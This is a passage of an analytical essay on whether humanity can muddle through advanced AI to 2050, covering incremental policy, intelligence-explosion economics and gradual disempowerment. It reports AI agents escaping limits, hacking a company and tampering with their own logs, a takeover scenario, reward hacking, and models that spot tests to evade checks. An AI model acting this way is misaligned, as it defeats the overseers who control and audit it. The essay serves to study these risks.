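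Developers often publish a security fix before it reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Bogaart and colleagues describe a recent experiment at Epoch AI in which GLM 5.3, a freely available open-weight model, used such fixes to break into six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not get the same result with Chrome.

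But the delay between closed and open models also gives defenders time. If open models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, a software company with access to the best closed model has about half a year to find its weak points before everyone can look for them. The Firefox test shows how a company can waste that time by writing a repair but delivering it too slowly. *It's 2030* gives reasons to expect defenders to win in the long run, because AI makes secure code cheaper to write and even a small hospital could afford an AI security team that works all night. *It's 2030* expresses less confidence about biological weapons.

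Biological attacks matter more for the forecast than cyberattacks. A cyberattack would have to be extraordinarily destructive to kill a tenth of humanity, so the world could suffer many of them and still muddle through. An engineered pandemic might reach that threshold, and vaccines take much longer to distribute than software updates.

### Rivals that leave each other alone

Some writers extend the idea of balance to people and AI systems with conflicting goals. They point out that such conflicts seldom end in extermination in nature. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves find more rodents there. People and jellyfish can hurt each other but mostly keep their distance, since that takes less effort than fighting. Most species ignore each other. Greater ability would make it easier for an AI to destroy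 humanity, but also easier to cooperate with people or avoid them. These writers therefore see no reason to expect a worse mix of outcomes with AI than in the rest of nature.

The coexistence of species with conflicting goals is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that such conflict must lead to extermination. But it is weak evidence about how likely extermination is, because a survey of living species leaves out those already driven to extinction. Those who make the argument also concede that indifference can be deadly, as it has been for many rainforest species whose land people wanted. The weaker side is usually safe when the stronger one needs it or would suffer heavy losses in a fight. People protect bees because they would struggle to replace them as pollinators, but an AI with enough robots might not need people for anything.

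Domestication also counts as a tolerable result in this argument, with Bengal cats as an example of animals that have benefited from it. But a domesticated humanity would have permanently lost control over its future, which is a catastrophe under the conditions set for 2050, however well people were treated.

### Lindblom's method

The other argument for muddling through is that societies often notice the harm a new technology does and then reduce it, even though they rarely foresee what the technology will do. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of British roads, where collisions with pedestrians rose and later fell, partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, though no single measure made cars safe.

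The theory behind this case comes from Lindblom's 1959 essay *The Science of "Muddling Through"*. Lindblom thought officials could not solve any complicated problem the way the textbooks of his day recommended, by ranking all the values at stake, surveying every possible policy, predicting the results of each and choosing the best. People disagree about values, often don't know what they want until they face a particular choice, and never have enough time or information.

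He called the alternative successive limited comparisons. An official starts from the policy already in force, considers a few others that differ from it slightly, and compares them only where they differ. For example, an official responsible for keeping inflation down can choose between two budgets, one with slightly lower inflation and slightly higher unemployment than the other, without a general theory of how much unemployment stable prices are worth. The official picks one, sees what happens and soon chooses again.

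People who disagree about goals can still agree on a step. A trade union and an intelligence agency might both support a rule that companies must report serious AI accidents, for different reasons. Lindblom's method ignores many consequences, which he accepted because he expected other agencies and interest groups to defend what one official overlooked. His theory therefore depends on many independent actors, as the balance-of-power argument does. He admitted that some interests have no strong defender, and that an official who moves only in small steps may miss an excellent policy that is very different from the current one.

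Small steps help because they resemble earlier ones, so people have some idea of what will follow. Each step also tests the prediction behind the last one. This works only if no single mistake is ruinous, the effects of a mistake appear before people take too many more steps, and somebody can reverse it or at least repair the damage.

### Where small steps fail

In 1964 the political scientist Yehezkel Dror replied that Lindblom's method suits only fairly stable societies. Present policies must already be more or less satisfactory, or small improvements will not be enough. The problems and the means of dealing with them must stay much the same over time, or experience with the last step will be a poor guide to the next. Dror also worried that Lindblom had given officials a respectable excuse for inertia.

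AI does badly on Dror's test of continuity because both the problem and the tools for dealing with it change with each generation of models, although some of the new tools are useful. In 1979 Lindblom answered the charge of inertia by arguing that a quick series of small changes can transform a society sooner than a rare large reform. This is a good answer if correction speeds up along with the technology. If a new leading model appears every three months and a regulator needs 18 months to notice a harm and change a rule, six generations of models will have appeared by the time the rule takes effect. A company that can correct its own product within a month has a much easier task.

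Ian Lustick, another political scientist, asked in 1980 what kinds of problems make small steps a poor strategy. One kind has thresholds, where a series of steps has almost no effect and the next has a very large one. A flood wall built to half the necessary height may provide no protection in a serious flood, so an official who judges the project by its results so far might cancel it. With AI, the danger itself could have a threshold. A system with bad intentions might behave well while it expected to lose a conflict, so every increase in its ability would look harmless until one allowed it to win.

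AI harms vary widely in how well they meet these conditions. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, patients and doctors may notice within weeks, and the company can change or withdraw the model. If an open-weight model turns out to be good at hacking, people will notice quickly too, but nobody can recall the copies, so defenders can only repair the targets. An AI-designed pathogen might give no warning before its release, and most of its damage would be permanent. Open weights therefore strengthen the argument from many developers, because they spread power more widely, but they weaken the argument from repeated partial fixes, because they make some mistakes irreversible.

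### Repairs outside the AI system

If nobody can recall a model, society can still change what happens after people get hold of it. Bernardi and colleagues call this adaptation. They describe harm as a chain in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and wider damage follows. Safety training and limits on access affect the first two links. Adaptation addresses the other three. Avoidance makes dangerous use harder or more costly, defence prevents that use from causing initial harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards.

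| Danger | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake emails that trick staff into giving hackers access | Make names and contact details harder to find | Train staff and restrict access to sensitive files | Keep false documents among the real ones, to mislead the thief |
| Election manipulation | Make it a crime and check that social media users are human | Show where images and videos come from | Investigate, and in extreme cases rerun the election |
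| Cyberattacks on power or water supplies | Detect intrusions and agree on how to prosecute across borders | Use AI in defence and share information | Keep backup systems and plans for rapid repair |

Each of these is a partial fix, but several weak ones can add up to decent protection. Adaptation matters more if governments won't restrict open models. Mozilla reports that the US government debated banning them in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

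Bernardi and colleagues offer the examples to help people think of measures, and don't claim that any particular one works. The examples fit human misuse better than an AI that acts on its own, because a human criminal usually has limited resources and can be afraid of prison. Adaptation also takes time. The six or seven months before open models catch up in cybersecurity may be enough to fix a browser, but probably not the computers of every hospital and town hall.

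Partial fixes can also make each other's problems worse. *It's 2030* includes a scenario in which people blame AI for job losses, and the backlash slows data centre construction. Computing power becomes scarce, and companies reserve it for their richest clients. After terrorists use AI in an attack, the American government restricts new models to national security and internal company research. China responds with its own secret programme, and eventually one side strikes first. The author calls this kind of outcome a "hot mess" and considers it the most likely way for AI to turn out very badly, though he expects a good outcome overall.

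The scenario is fictional, and its last step does not follow from the earlier ones. But it exposes a weakness in Lindblom's theory. In the scenario, each government responds to a visible problem with a limited measure, and nobody is responsible for how the measures work together.

### Success without dignity

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, applied the same outlook to AI takeover in 2023 and called it "success without dignity". He thought humanity had a better than 10% chance of avoiding a takeover even if AI safety research hardly grew and produced no surprising insights. He observed that most successful human ventures look dreadful up close, and he expected society's handling of AI to be just as bad, with weak standards, imperfect security and reckless people at the best companies. These flaws need not be fatal, just as a bed net full of holes may still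 prevent malaria.

Karnofsky imagined that developers would first make AI of roughly human ability behave as they wanted. They would use fallible methods, such as using AI to check other models for signs of danger, making determined attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and training models based on what happens inside them. If these methods were cheap and good enough, well-behaved systems would greatly outnumber the others. The well-behaved systems could then do much of the work of making later AI safe, monitoring it, and convincing governments of any danger.

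One of Karnofsky's reasons for hope is out of date. In 2023 the leading models had learned mostly by predicting text, with very little reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Karnofsky liked this because a model rewarded for results may learn to deceive the people who judge those results, but he correctly guessed that it would not last. The reasoning models that companies have developed since late 2024 rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

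Newer evidence also supports him. According to *It's 2030*, current models cheat, disobey and make things up, but their failures usually relate to their assigned task. They generally do not pretend to work on it while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. If this is true, one AI, even a stronger one, can monitor another with little risk that the two will conspire. *It's 2030* does not attribute the absence of plots to a lack of ability. It cites an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, with a 125-page reasoning summary, as evidence that a model can follow a long plan.

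Still, a fix that works on weak systems may fail on strong ones. Karnofsky himself listed several ways this could happen. A stronger model may recognise when it is being tested. People may no longer be able to judge which of two AI systems is right in an argument about safety. A model trained on its own internal states may learn to disguise them.

Several safeguards do not help much if one ability defeats them all. Suppose a company has four independent checks, each of which misses a fifth of dangerous actions. Only one dangerous action in 625 gets past all four. Now suppose a stronger model can tell 5% of the time that it is being checked, and then behaves well until the checks are over. About one dangerous action in 19 now gets through, and a fifth check of the same kind would hardly change that. The company could not have foreseen this problem from its record with weaker models.

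Even if Karnofsky is right, his argument supports survival more than muddling through. He thought AI might go from roughly human level to far more capable in only months, and that this might be long enough for AI systems to do a great deal of safety work. He also expected these systems to transform the world enormously. If humanity survives this way, the world could be muddled for decades, but AI could also solve most of humanity's main problems within a few years.

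## The reply that self-improving AI would end the muddle

Slow adoption, competition and partial fixes can keep the world muddling through only if people have time to react. Critics reply that recursive self-improvement could eliminate that time. It would start inside a few AI companies, and the resulting systems could far exceed human ability before anyone outside those companies had responded.

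### Why it would start inside AI companies

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give several reasons to think that AI companies will automate their own research before most other work. The work is digital, many of its results are easy to measure, and automating it gives a company a large advantage over its rivals. AI companies also have plenty of data on how their staff work, and nobody understands AI research better than they do. Automation therefore faces less friction there than almost anywhere else. Chan and colleagues concentrate on an explosion driven by software alone, because a better AI model can start helping with research almost as soon as it exists, while a new chip factory takes years to build.

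The automated workforce could be very large. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). In one set of tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours, or one working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands. The calculation assumes that AI as good as an expert researcher would cost no more to run than today's models. It also counts workers rather than results, and millions of researchers may not achieve much if they have to wait for the same chips to run their experiments.

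Outsiders might not notice an intelligence explosion for some time, because companies use their newest systems internally first. Existing reporting laws either cover internal use poorly or don't specify what a company has to report. Chan and colleagues expect progress during an explosion to outpace normal policymaking, so they want governments to prepare responses in advance.

### The feedback loop step by step

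If AI does all the research and the supply of chips stays the same, whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on a number that economists call r. It is the number of times software capability doubles when the total research effort so far doubles once.

1. Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of capability takes more research than the one before, by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling of capability also doubles the amount of research that AI does per month.
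3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

With r = 1.5, each doubling takes 1.59 times as much research as the last, but the workforce is twice as productive, so the doubling takes only 0.79 times as long. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the second takes 4.8 and the third 3.8. The infinite series adds up to 6 ÷ (1 − 0.79), or about 29 months. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much research as the last and 1.35 times as long, so progress slows even though AI does all the work. The threshold is r = 1, where every doubling takes the same time.

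| r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Time for five doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6 months | 2.4 months | 20 months | 26 months |
| 1.07 | 6 months | 5 months | 27 months | 49 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 30 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 6 months | 20 months | 59 months | 321 months |

If r were 1.5, a regulator that needs 18 months to change a rule would struggle to keep up. About four doublings would happen before the rule took effect, and all the remaining doublings would follow within the next 11 months.

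An infinite number of doublings is impossible. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, explain that such growth usually bends into an S-shaped curve in the real world. Nobody knows where the bend would come in AI research. Some improvements have a low ceiling. For example, if a program uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves the parts of the process it is good at and progress then slows until the other parts catch up.

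It is also unclear what a doubling of capability means. In the simplest case, efficiency doubles. After ten doublings, a company could run 1,024 times as many copies of a model on the same chips, but each copy would be no smarter. Chan and colleagues concede that there is no agreed way to combine efficiency gains with progress that lets AI do new things.

Whether the world could still muddle through depends on how far the explosion goes before it fades. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate a chance of about 60% that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. The world muddled through the 30 months of progress between GPT-4o and the best models of November 2026. A similar change in under a year would be harder to handle, especially with much stronger AI at the start, but it would not necessarily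 end the muddle. An explosion that compressed decades of progress probably would end it.

### Estimates of r

Nobody has observed fully automated AI research, so economists estimate r from history by comparing how quickly algorithms became more efficient with how quickly the research effort behind them grew. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) presents his estimate alongside those of Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and Ege Erdil and colleagues, among others.

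| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several domains | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
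| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend below it. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results across three fields and calculate that, after full automation, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 17 months. Their averages imply that doubling the researchers more than doubles progress, which is odd, since large teams usually duplicate some of their work. If doubling the researchers only doubled progress and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would still take only about 23 months, so the result depends much more on r than on this assumption.

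The estimates of r could be too low or too high. Most of them leave out improvements that companies make after a model's initial training, and counting these would raise r. But the data come from years when companies were also buying far more computing power. Some of the progress that economists credit to research may have required the extra chips, and would not continue if the supply of chips stayed fixed.

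This second problem could be large enough to change the answer. Tadepalli cites a study that retrained old AI designs with and without particular innovations. It accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale, leaving only a 2.6-fold gain from the rest. Dividing that slow growth by the growth in research staff, as Tadepalli does with his main estimate, gives an r of about 0.1. The fastest of the four rates he considers gives about 1.4. The periods do not match well, as he acknowledges for his own data, so neither figure is reliable. Still, a range from 0.1 to 1.4 is too wide to show whether to expect an explosion.

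Tadepalli also doubts that a single number is enough. In his model, an explosion requires AI to become cheaper to run, which increases the number of automated researchers. AI also has to learn to do more kinds of research task, or the tasks that still need people will delay the rest. He ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the published evidence. AI became cheap fast enough in 56% of them and learned new tasks fast enough in 85%, but both happened in only 49%. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. An explosion at his central value of 1.07 would also be rather slow, since ten doublings would take four years in the table above.

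Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive while the company's models gained about 16 points. That is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably exaggerated. However, the 15% threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient every year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of ten times a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, and 9% would then be enough. They also expect the gain per point to keep rising. Their calculation is therefore only a weak reason to doubt that a self-sustaining acceleration had begun by September 2026.

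### The shortage of computing power

The feedback loop above leaves out experiments. Human and AI researchers both have to test their ideas, and in AI this takes a lot of computing power. If extra thinking cannot make up for a shortage of chips, a million automated researchers will spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and looked at how the companies changed their mix of the two as wages and chip prices changed. If the elasticity is above 1, more researchers can make up for fewer chips. If it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits progress, and an intelligence explosion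 becomes implausible.

Their two versions of the calculation gave opposite answers. The elasticity was 2.58 when they assumed that any computing power helps research, so thinking could replace chips quite easily. It fell to about zero when they assumed that researchers have to run experiments nearly as large as the latest models. Under this assumption, experiments cost more as the latest models grow, and extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

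Both results are weak evidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and they urge caution themselves. They also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power for experiments and 10% for final training runs. The two ratios may be based on different definitions of research, but they are very far apart. The error would weaken the pessimistic version most, because it depends directly on how many large experiments a company has the computing power to run.

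AI might get around the shortage by learning more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size were as informative as a full-size one, a company could run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed gain does not change the conditions for an explosion. For that, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests as the largest models grew. A single thousandfold gain could still produce a lot of progress before the shortage returned.

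Training time is a related constraint. A leading model can take three months or more to train, while the fifth doubling in the table, with r = 1.5, takes only 2.4 months. A company could keep improving one model instead of training a new one each time, but Chan and colleagues do not know how far that can go. Data could also run short, although this is less of a problem for AI research than for biology, because an AI can quickly test whether a change to a program works.

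The shortage of computing power is the best technical reason to expect a short intelligence explosion or none. It is a weaker reason to be confident that we will muddle through, because only the AI companies have the data that could show how much the shortage matters.

### Christiano's argument

In November 2026 Paul Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was a reasonable chance of AI much better than humans at almost everything within a year. Christiano, who was speaking as a private citizen, heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback. He used to lead AI safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute and recently joined OpenAI's board.

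Christiano's main short-term worry is a feedback loop in which automation rapidly increases both the quality and the quantity of the labour that goes into AI research (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). He thinks it quite likely that people would lose the ability to control the systems at some point during a rapid intelligence explosion. He also argues that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left humans very little chance of competing with it or controlling it (summarised in Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

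Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, outlines how such an AI could overturn the political order. A large group of AI agents inside a company gains effective control of the company and copies itself to computers elsewhere. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that depends on the internet and overthrow the government. In this scenario AI gains power without first spreading through hospitals, law firms and government offices, so slow adoption in those places does not prevent the takeover.

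A much smaller version of the first step has already happened, in an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI had given about 1,200 AI agents hacking tests to complete separately. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and got onto the internet without permission. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. This is good evidence that agents inside a company can get past its limits, but much weaker evidence that they could hold on to power against a government trying to stop them, which is the hardest part of the scenario.

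Christiano also doubts that fixes for current models will work on superintelligence. One common problem is reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted. In Patel's summary, Christiano expects fixes for reward hacking and better graders, the systems that score a model's work, to help for the next few generations of models. But he gives no single current approach a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. A grader can only reward good work that it recognises, and recognising it becomes difficult once the work is beyond any human expert. During an explosion, the few generations for which these fixes help might last only months.

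Combining several approaches would not help much if most of them would fail together against an AI that could mislead the people checking it. The remaining hope is that AI itself finds a solution during the intelligence explosion. People would then have to quickly judge the work of systems they could not yet fully trust.

Christiano's forecast assumes that nobody slows down. He wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. If they did, and governments then spent years arguing about when to resume, the world would be muddling through in the sense used here. He sees very little chance of a smooth transition, which is also compatible with muddling through. The risk of theft is the more serious problem, because a company that pauses with a very powerful model on poorly protected computers may lose it to a rival that does not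 pause.

### What would stay slow

Someone who expects muddling through can accept that AI research may speed up and still doubt that the rest of the world would. Chan and colleagues themselves allow that even superhuman AI might not accelerate technology much, because it would still need time for scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials, and regulatory approval. Politics can also slow progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

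These delays are a good reason to doubt that superintelligence would quickly end disease and poverty. Even after an intelligence explosion, running clinical trials and building clinics and power stations would take years.

The same delays give much less protection against harm. Chan and colleagues point out that a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Slow politics also adds to the danger, because a legislature that takes two years to pass a law will take as long to respond to an emergency. Opposition to new data centres does little to stop an intelligence explosion that runs on existing ones.

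An AI's dependence on people for physical production is a better defence against the later steps of a takeover. An AI that controlled the internet would still need people to run power stations, repair equipment and make new chips, and wrecking the economy would cut off its own supplies. This would give people some bargaining power until robots could do the work. But the AI could keep people working by paying, persuading or threatening them, much as human rulers do, so its need for workers does not guarantee that humans stay in charge.

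AI might also get very good at research without getting equally good at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter for the economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones. They think an explosion in narrow abilities is more likely in the near term, with breakthroughs in mathematics and software but slow progress in messier fields. Such an AI might be poor at politics, which would make Christiano's scenario less likely. But it might still be excellent at hacking, which is how the scenario starts, because a computer can check whether an attack worked.

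Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, accepts part of this objection, conceding that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at ordinary jobs. Yet he now expects superintelligence by 2030, though earlier in the year he thought it would take most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he attributes the change partly to AI's progress in fields where its answers are easy to check. He thinks AI research is similar enough to those fields that AI will soon master it, and that the automated researchers will then produce AI that matches the best experts in every field. The second claim is weaker, because faster research on algorithms does not by itself give AI experience of messy human work.

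Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI blog Interconnects, is more sceptical of the mood behind such forecasts. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) observes that OpenAI and Anthropic are unusual in having thousands of AI agents at work at once, and that the competitive culture around them in San Francisco amplifies any worry about AI. He recalls that the main dangers people warned of in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive on schedule. This is a fair reason to distrust precise dates, but it does not help decide whether r is above 1. If self-improvement were about to start at these two companies, one would also expect to see AI agents concentrated there.

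If an intelligence explosion happened and people kept control of the resulting superintelligent systems, they could still muddle through for decades, because experiments, construction and politics are slow. If people lost control permanently, the muddling through would end, even if hospitals and courts took years to change.

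## The reply that competition would erode human control

People could also lose control without an intelligence explosion. Some critics expect muddling through to end even if AI improves steadily, several developers stay about level and most partial fixes work for a while. They argue that companies and governments that let AI make their decisions would outgrow those that wait for humans to decide.

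### A gentle start and a bad end

In autumn 2025 Raemon, who writes on the forum LessWrong, published *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, an essay for readers who expect life to go on roughly as usual, only faster and messier. Raemon grants that the first superintelligent systems are fairly kind, that experiments on weaker AI are a decent guide to stronger AI, and that defensive technology stops most systems that try to spread out of control. But Raemon also assumes that governments never agree on a worldwide halt and that nobody finds a way to keep AI's goals safe at every level of ability. Raemon guesses that most biological humans would be gone 10 to 80 years later. Some would have died, and others might have copied their minds onto computers under pressure or given up much of their humanity to keep up.

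If this gentle transition happened in 2030, the range would run from 2040 to 2110, so the world could still be muddling through in 2050. Raemon considers 80 years very unrealistic and doubts that the transition would be so gentle.

Raemon's proposed mechanism is evolution among AI systems, an idea taken from the economist Robin Hanson. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify. Some will try to acquire as much as they can, and their copies will do the same. This does little harm while the solar system has plenty of unused matter and energy. Once these run short, the most acquisitive systems own the most and can take what the others have. AI also works so fast that one year might bring as much change as hundreds or thousands of years of human history. The kindness of the first generation may therefore not last long.

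Raemon compares the temptation to the computer game Factorio, in which a stranded traveller has to build factories on an inhabited planet. Raemon tried to leave the natives alone, but the only oil field in sight lay in the middle of their colony, and finding another took a long time. The settlement of North America is better evidence than a game, because the settlers who took land there had ordinary human morals, and those morals did not protect the people already living there.

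Evolution among AI systems is possible, but the essay gives little reason to think it would take decades rather than centuries. Software can make exact copies of itself, so an AI that wants its successors to share its goals is much more likely to succeed than any animal. Raemon accepts that benevolent superintelligent systems could agree on permanent safeguards if they did so while they were still the strongest. A reader added that if defenders can hold a region of space against any attacker, people who fall behind would survive, though they would lose the rest of the universe.

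### Why governments and firms serve people

A better-known version of the argument starts from present-day institutions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people influence these institutions deliberately, as when they vote or choose what to buy, and also because the institutions need them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and it can fall if the soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd. A firm needs workers, who can strike or leave.

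AI weakens the second kind of influence, and that in turn weakens the first. Suppose firms replace most of their staff with AI. Wages fall, and the government collects less tax from workers and more from AI companies. The government then has more reason to listen to the companies and less to listen to the workers, who now depend on it for their income. Meanwhile, AI produces much of what people read and watch, including arguments for giving AI more authority. All of this could happen without anyone planning it or any AI seeking power.

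Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which fund themselves from natural resources such as oil. A government that can pay its police out of oil revenue needs little from its citizens and often gives them little say. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, so institutions can outlive the conditions that made them necessary. Governments would also not stop needing their citizens all at once. The median economist in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected more than half of American adults to be in the labour force in 2050, even if AI became very capable.

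The loss of control can be relative or absolute. In a relative loss, people may be richer than ever while AI systems make nearly all the important decisions. In an absolute loss, people can no longer protect even their basic interests. A relative loss is much easier to imagine happening by 2050, and people might not mind it much until they wanted to change something.

Keeping a person involved in each decision does not guarantee human control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, describes a situation in which AI distorts a user's view of reality, value judgements or actions. Relying on AI does not always have this effect. But if teams of people and AI outperformed people working alone, and the people in them often lost their own judgement in this way, such teams could take over much of the economy even though a person still approved every decision.

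Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the process is gradual only compared with a sudden takeover, and could be over in a few years.

### How fast the slower group would shrink

How quickly competition would erode human control depends mainly on how much growth an organisation gives up by keeping humans in charge. If human-led organisations and their rivals both grow steadily, and the rivals' annual growth rate is higher by g, the relative size of the human-led group is multiplied by e^(−gt) over t years. It halves every 0.693 ÷ g years, which is about 35 years for a difference of 2 percentage points and about 3.5 years for a difference of 20.

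Suppose human-led organisations make up 90% of the economy at the start of 2027.

| Growth given up each year | Relative size halves every | Human-led share at the start of 2050 | Share falls below half in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 35 years | 85% | 2136 |
| 5 points | 14 years | 74% | 2070 |
| 10 points | 7 years | 47% | 2048 |
| 20 points | 3.5 years | 8% | 2037 |

If human-led organisations grew 2 percentage points a year more slowly than their competitors, they would still have about two thirds of the economy in 2100. Competition of this kind therefore threatens to end muddling through before 2050 only if human control reduces annual growth by roughly 10 percentage points.

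A company that removed people from its decisions today would probably do worse, because the leading models still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. As AI improves, keeping people involved should help less and could become a disadvantage. If AI could go through the arguments of a board meeting in seconds and reach a better decision, a company whose directors needed three weeks would be at a serious disadvantage. It is hard to say how serious, because few companies compete on how quickly their boards decide.

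The calculation also assumes that the cost recurs every year. Suppose instead that a company makes its AI trustworthy through a one-time expense that shrinks it by a fifth, and then grows as fast as its competitors. If all human-led organisations did this, their share would fall from 90% to 88% and stay there. Much of the disagreement about gradual disempowerment is about whether safety is a one-time or a recurring expense.

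Another assumption is that organisations never switch between human and AI control. In practice, managers who saw a rival growing 10 percentage points faster might hand their own decisions to AI within a year, and human control could disappear from the economy without any organisation going bankrupt. A law requiring human approval for certain decisions would counter this pressure by imposing the same burden on everyone.

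Human-led organisations could also fall behind without shrinking. If they grew at 3% a year, they would double in size by 2050 even in the last row of the table. People could live well on that, unless they had to bid against the AI-led organisations for the same land and electricity.

### Ownership, taxes, customers and law

In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is sure that human labour will eventually be unable to compete with AI, but thinks that human values might still compete. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, someone else does the work, but it serves what the parents care about. Similarly, people could let AI run a business exactly as a ruthless rival would, and decide only what to do with the profits. Human control would then barely slow growth.

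Carlsmith lists several ways this could fail. Decent owners may refuse to lie or to exploit anyone. They have fragile human bodies to protect, and they may spend money to keep their AI's goals from drifting. The worst competitor he imagines is a "locust", which wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. Agreements can stop an arms race because both sides would rather have fewer weapons, but they can't stop locusts, which have no interest in slowing down. Somebody would have to prevent locusts from arising or contain them.

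In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson doubts that people would lose their economic power at all. If AI systems earn no wages, he argues, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax more than half of that income and give it to people. People with money would also still be the customers for the films, news and ideas AI produces, so they could reward what benefits them. And only a few dozen people lead the dominant states and AI companies. With truthful AI advisers, these leaders would foresee their own loss of power and have strong reason to agree on how to stop it.

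Davidson's argument depends heavily on the state. Shares are worth something only while courts enforce property rights, and taxes help people only while the government wants to help them. Kulveit and colleagues regard this as a weakness of redistribution in general, because it relies entirely on the state, which needs its citizens less and less. A worker who loses all her savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on dividends or state payments has no other income if they stop.

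Formal power can also outlast real power. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, although the king has no say in how the money is spent. Shareholders and ministers might end up in a similar position, with AI acting in their name. But English kings resisted losing their power. Parliament fought a civil war and beheaded Charles I, and James II later lost his throne. If the leaders of states and companies resisted as hard, the loss of human control would look more like a series of conflicts than a gradual decline.

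Davidson mainly expects power to become concentrated among a few people. He thinks this, or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals, is about ten times as likely as a future in which AI does what its developers want and all humans lose power anyway. But a small elite that nobody could ever remove would also end muddling through. So his objections give more reason to doubt that AI will end up in charge than to expect muddling through to last.

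Davidson also describes a version of the argument that he finds more convincing than he expected. In it, about twenty AI companies compete in several parts of the world, and their systems don't seek power but don't quite serve their users either. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the long-term risks. Those who insist on truthful AI launch fewer companies and slowly lose ground. He thinks this may not last, because millions of AI systems would be working on making AI trustworthy and would probably either succeed or turn out to be sabotaging the work.

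Competition has also produced much of what people value. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in a December 2025 keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop that human values evolved through competition for scarce resources. For example, when one individual tries to take over, the others have a reason to band together against him. This kind of cooperation would protect people less against AI far stronger than they are.

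### Many moderate dangers at once

Competition could also end muddling through more abruptly, as Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research described in *Catastrophe through Chaos* in early 2025. He calls this his median scenario for a catastrophe, but also considers it plausible that AI development will go very well.

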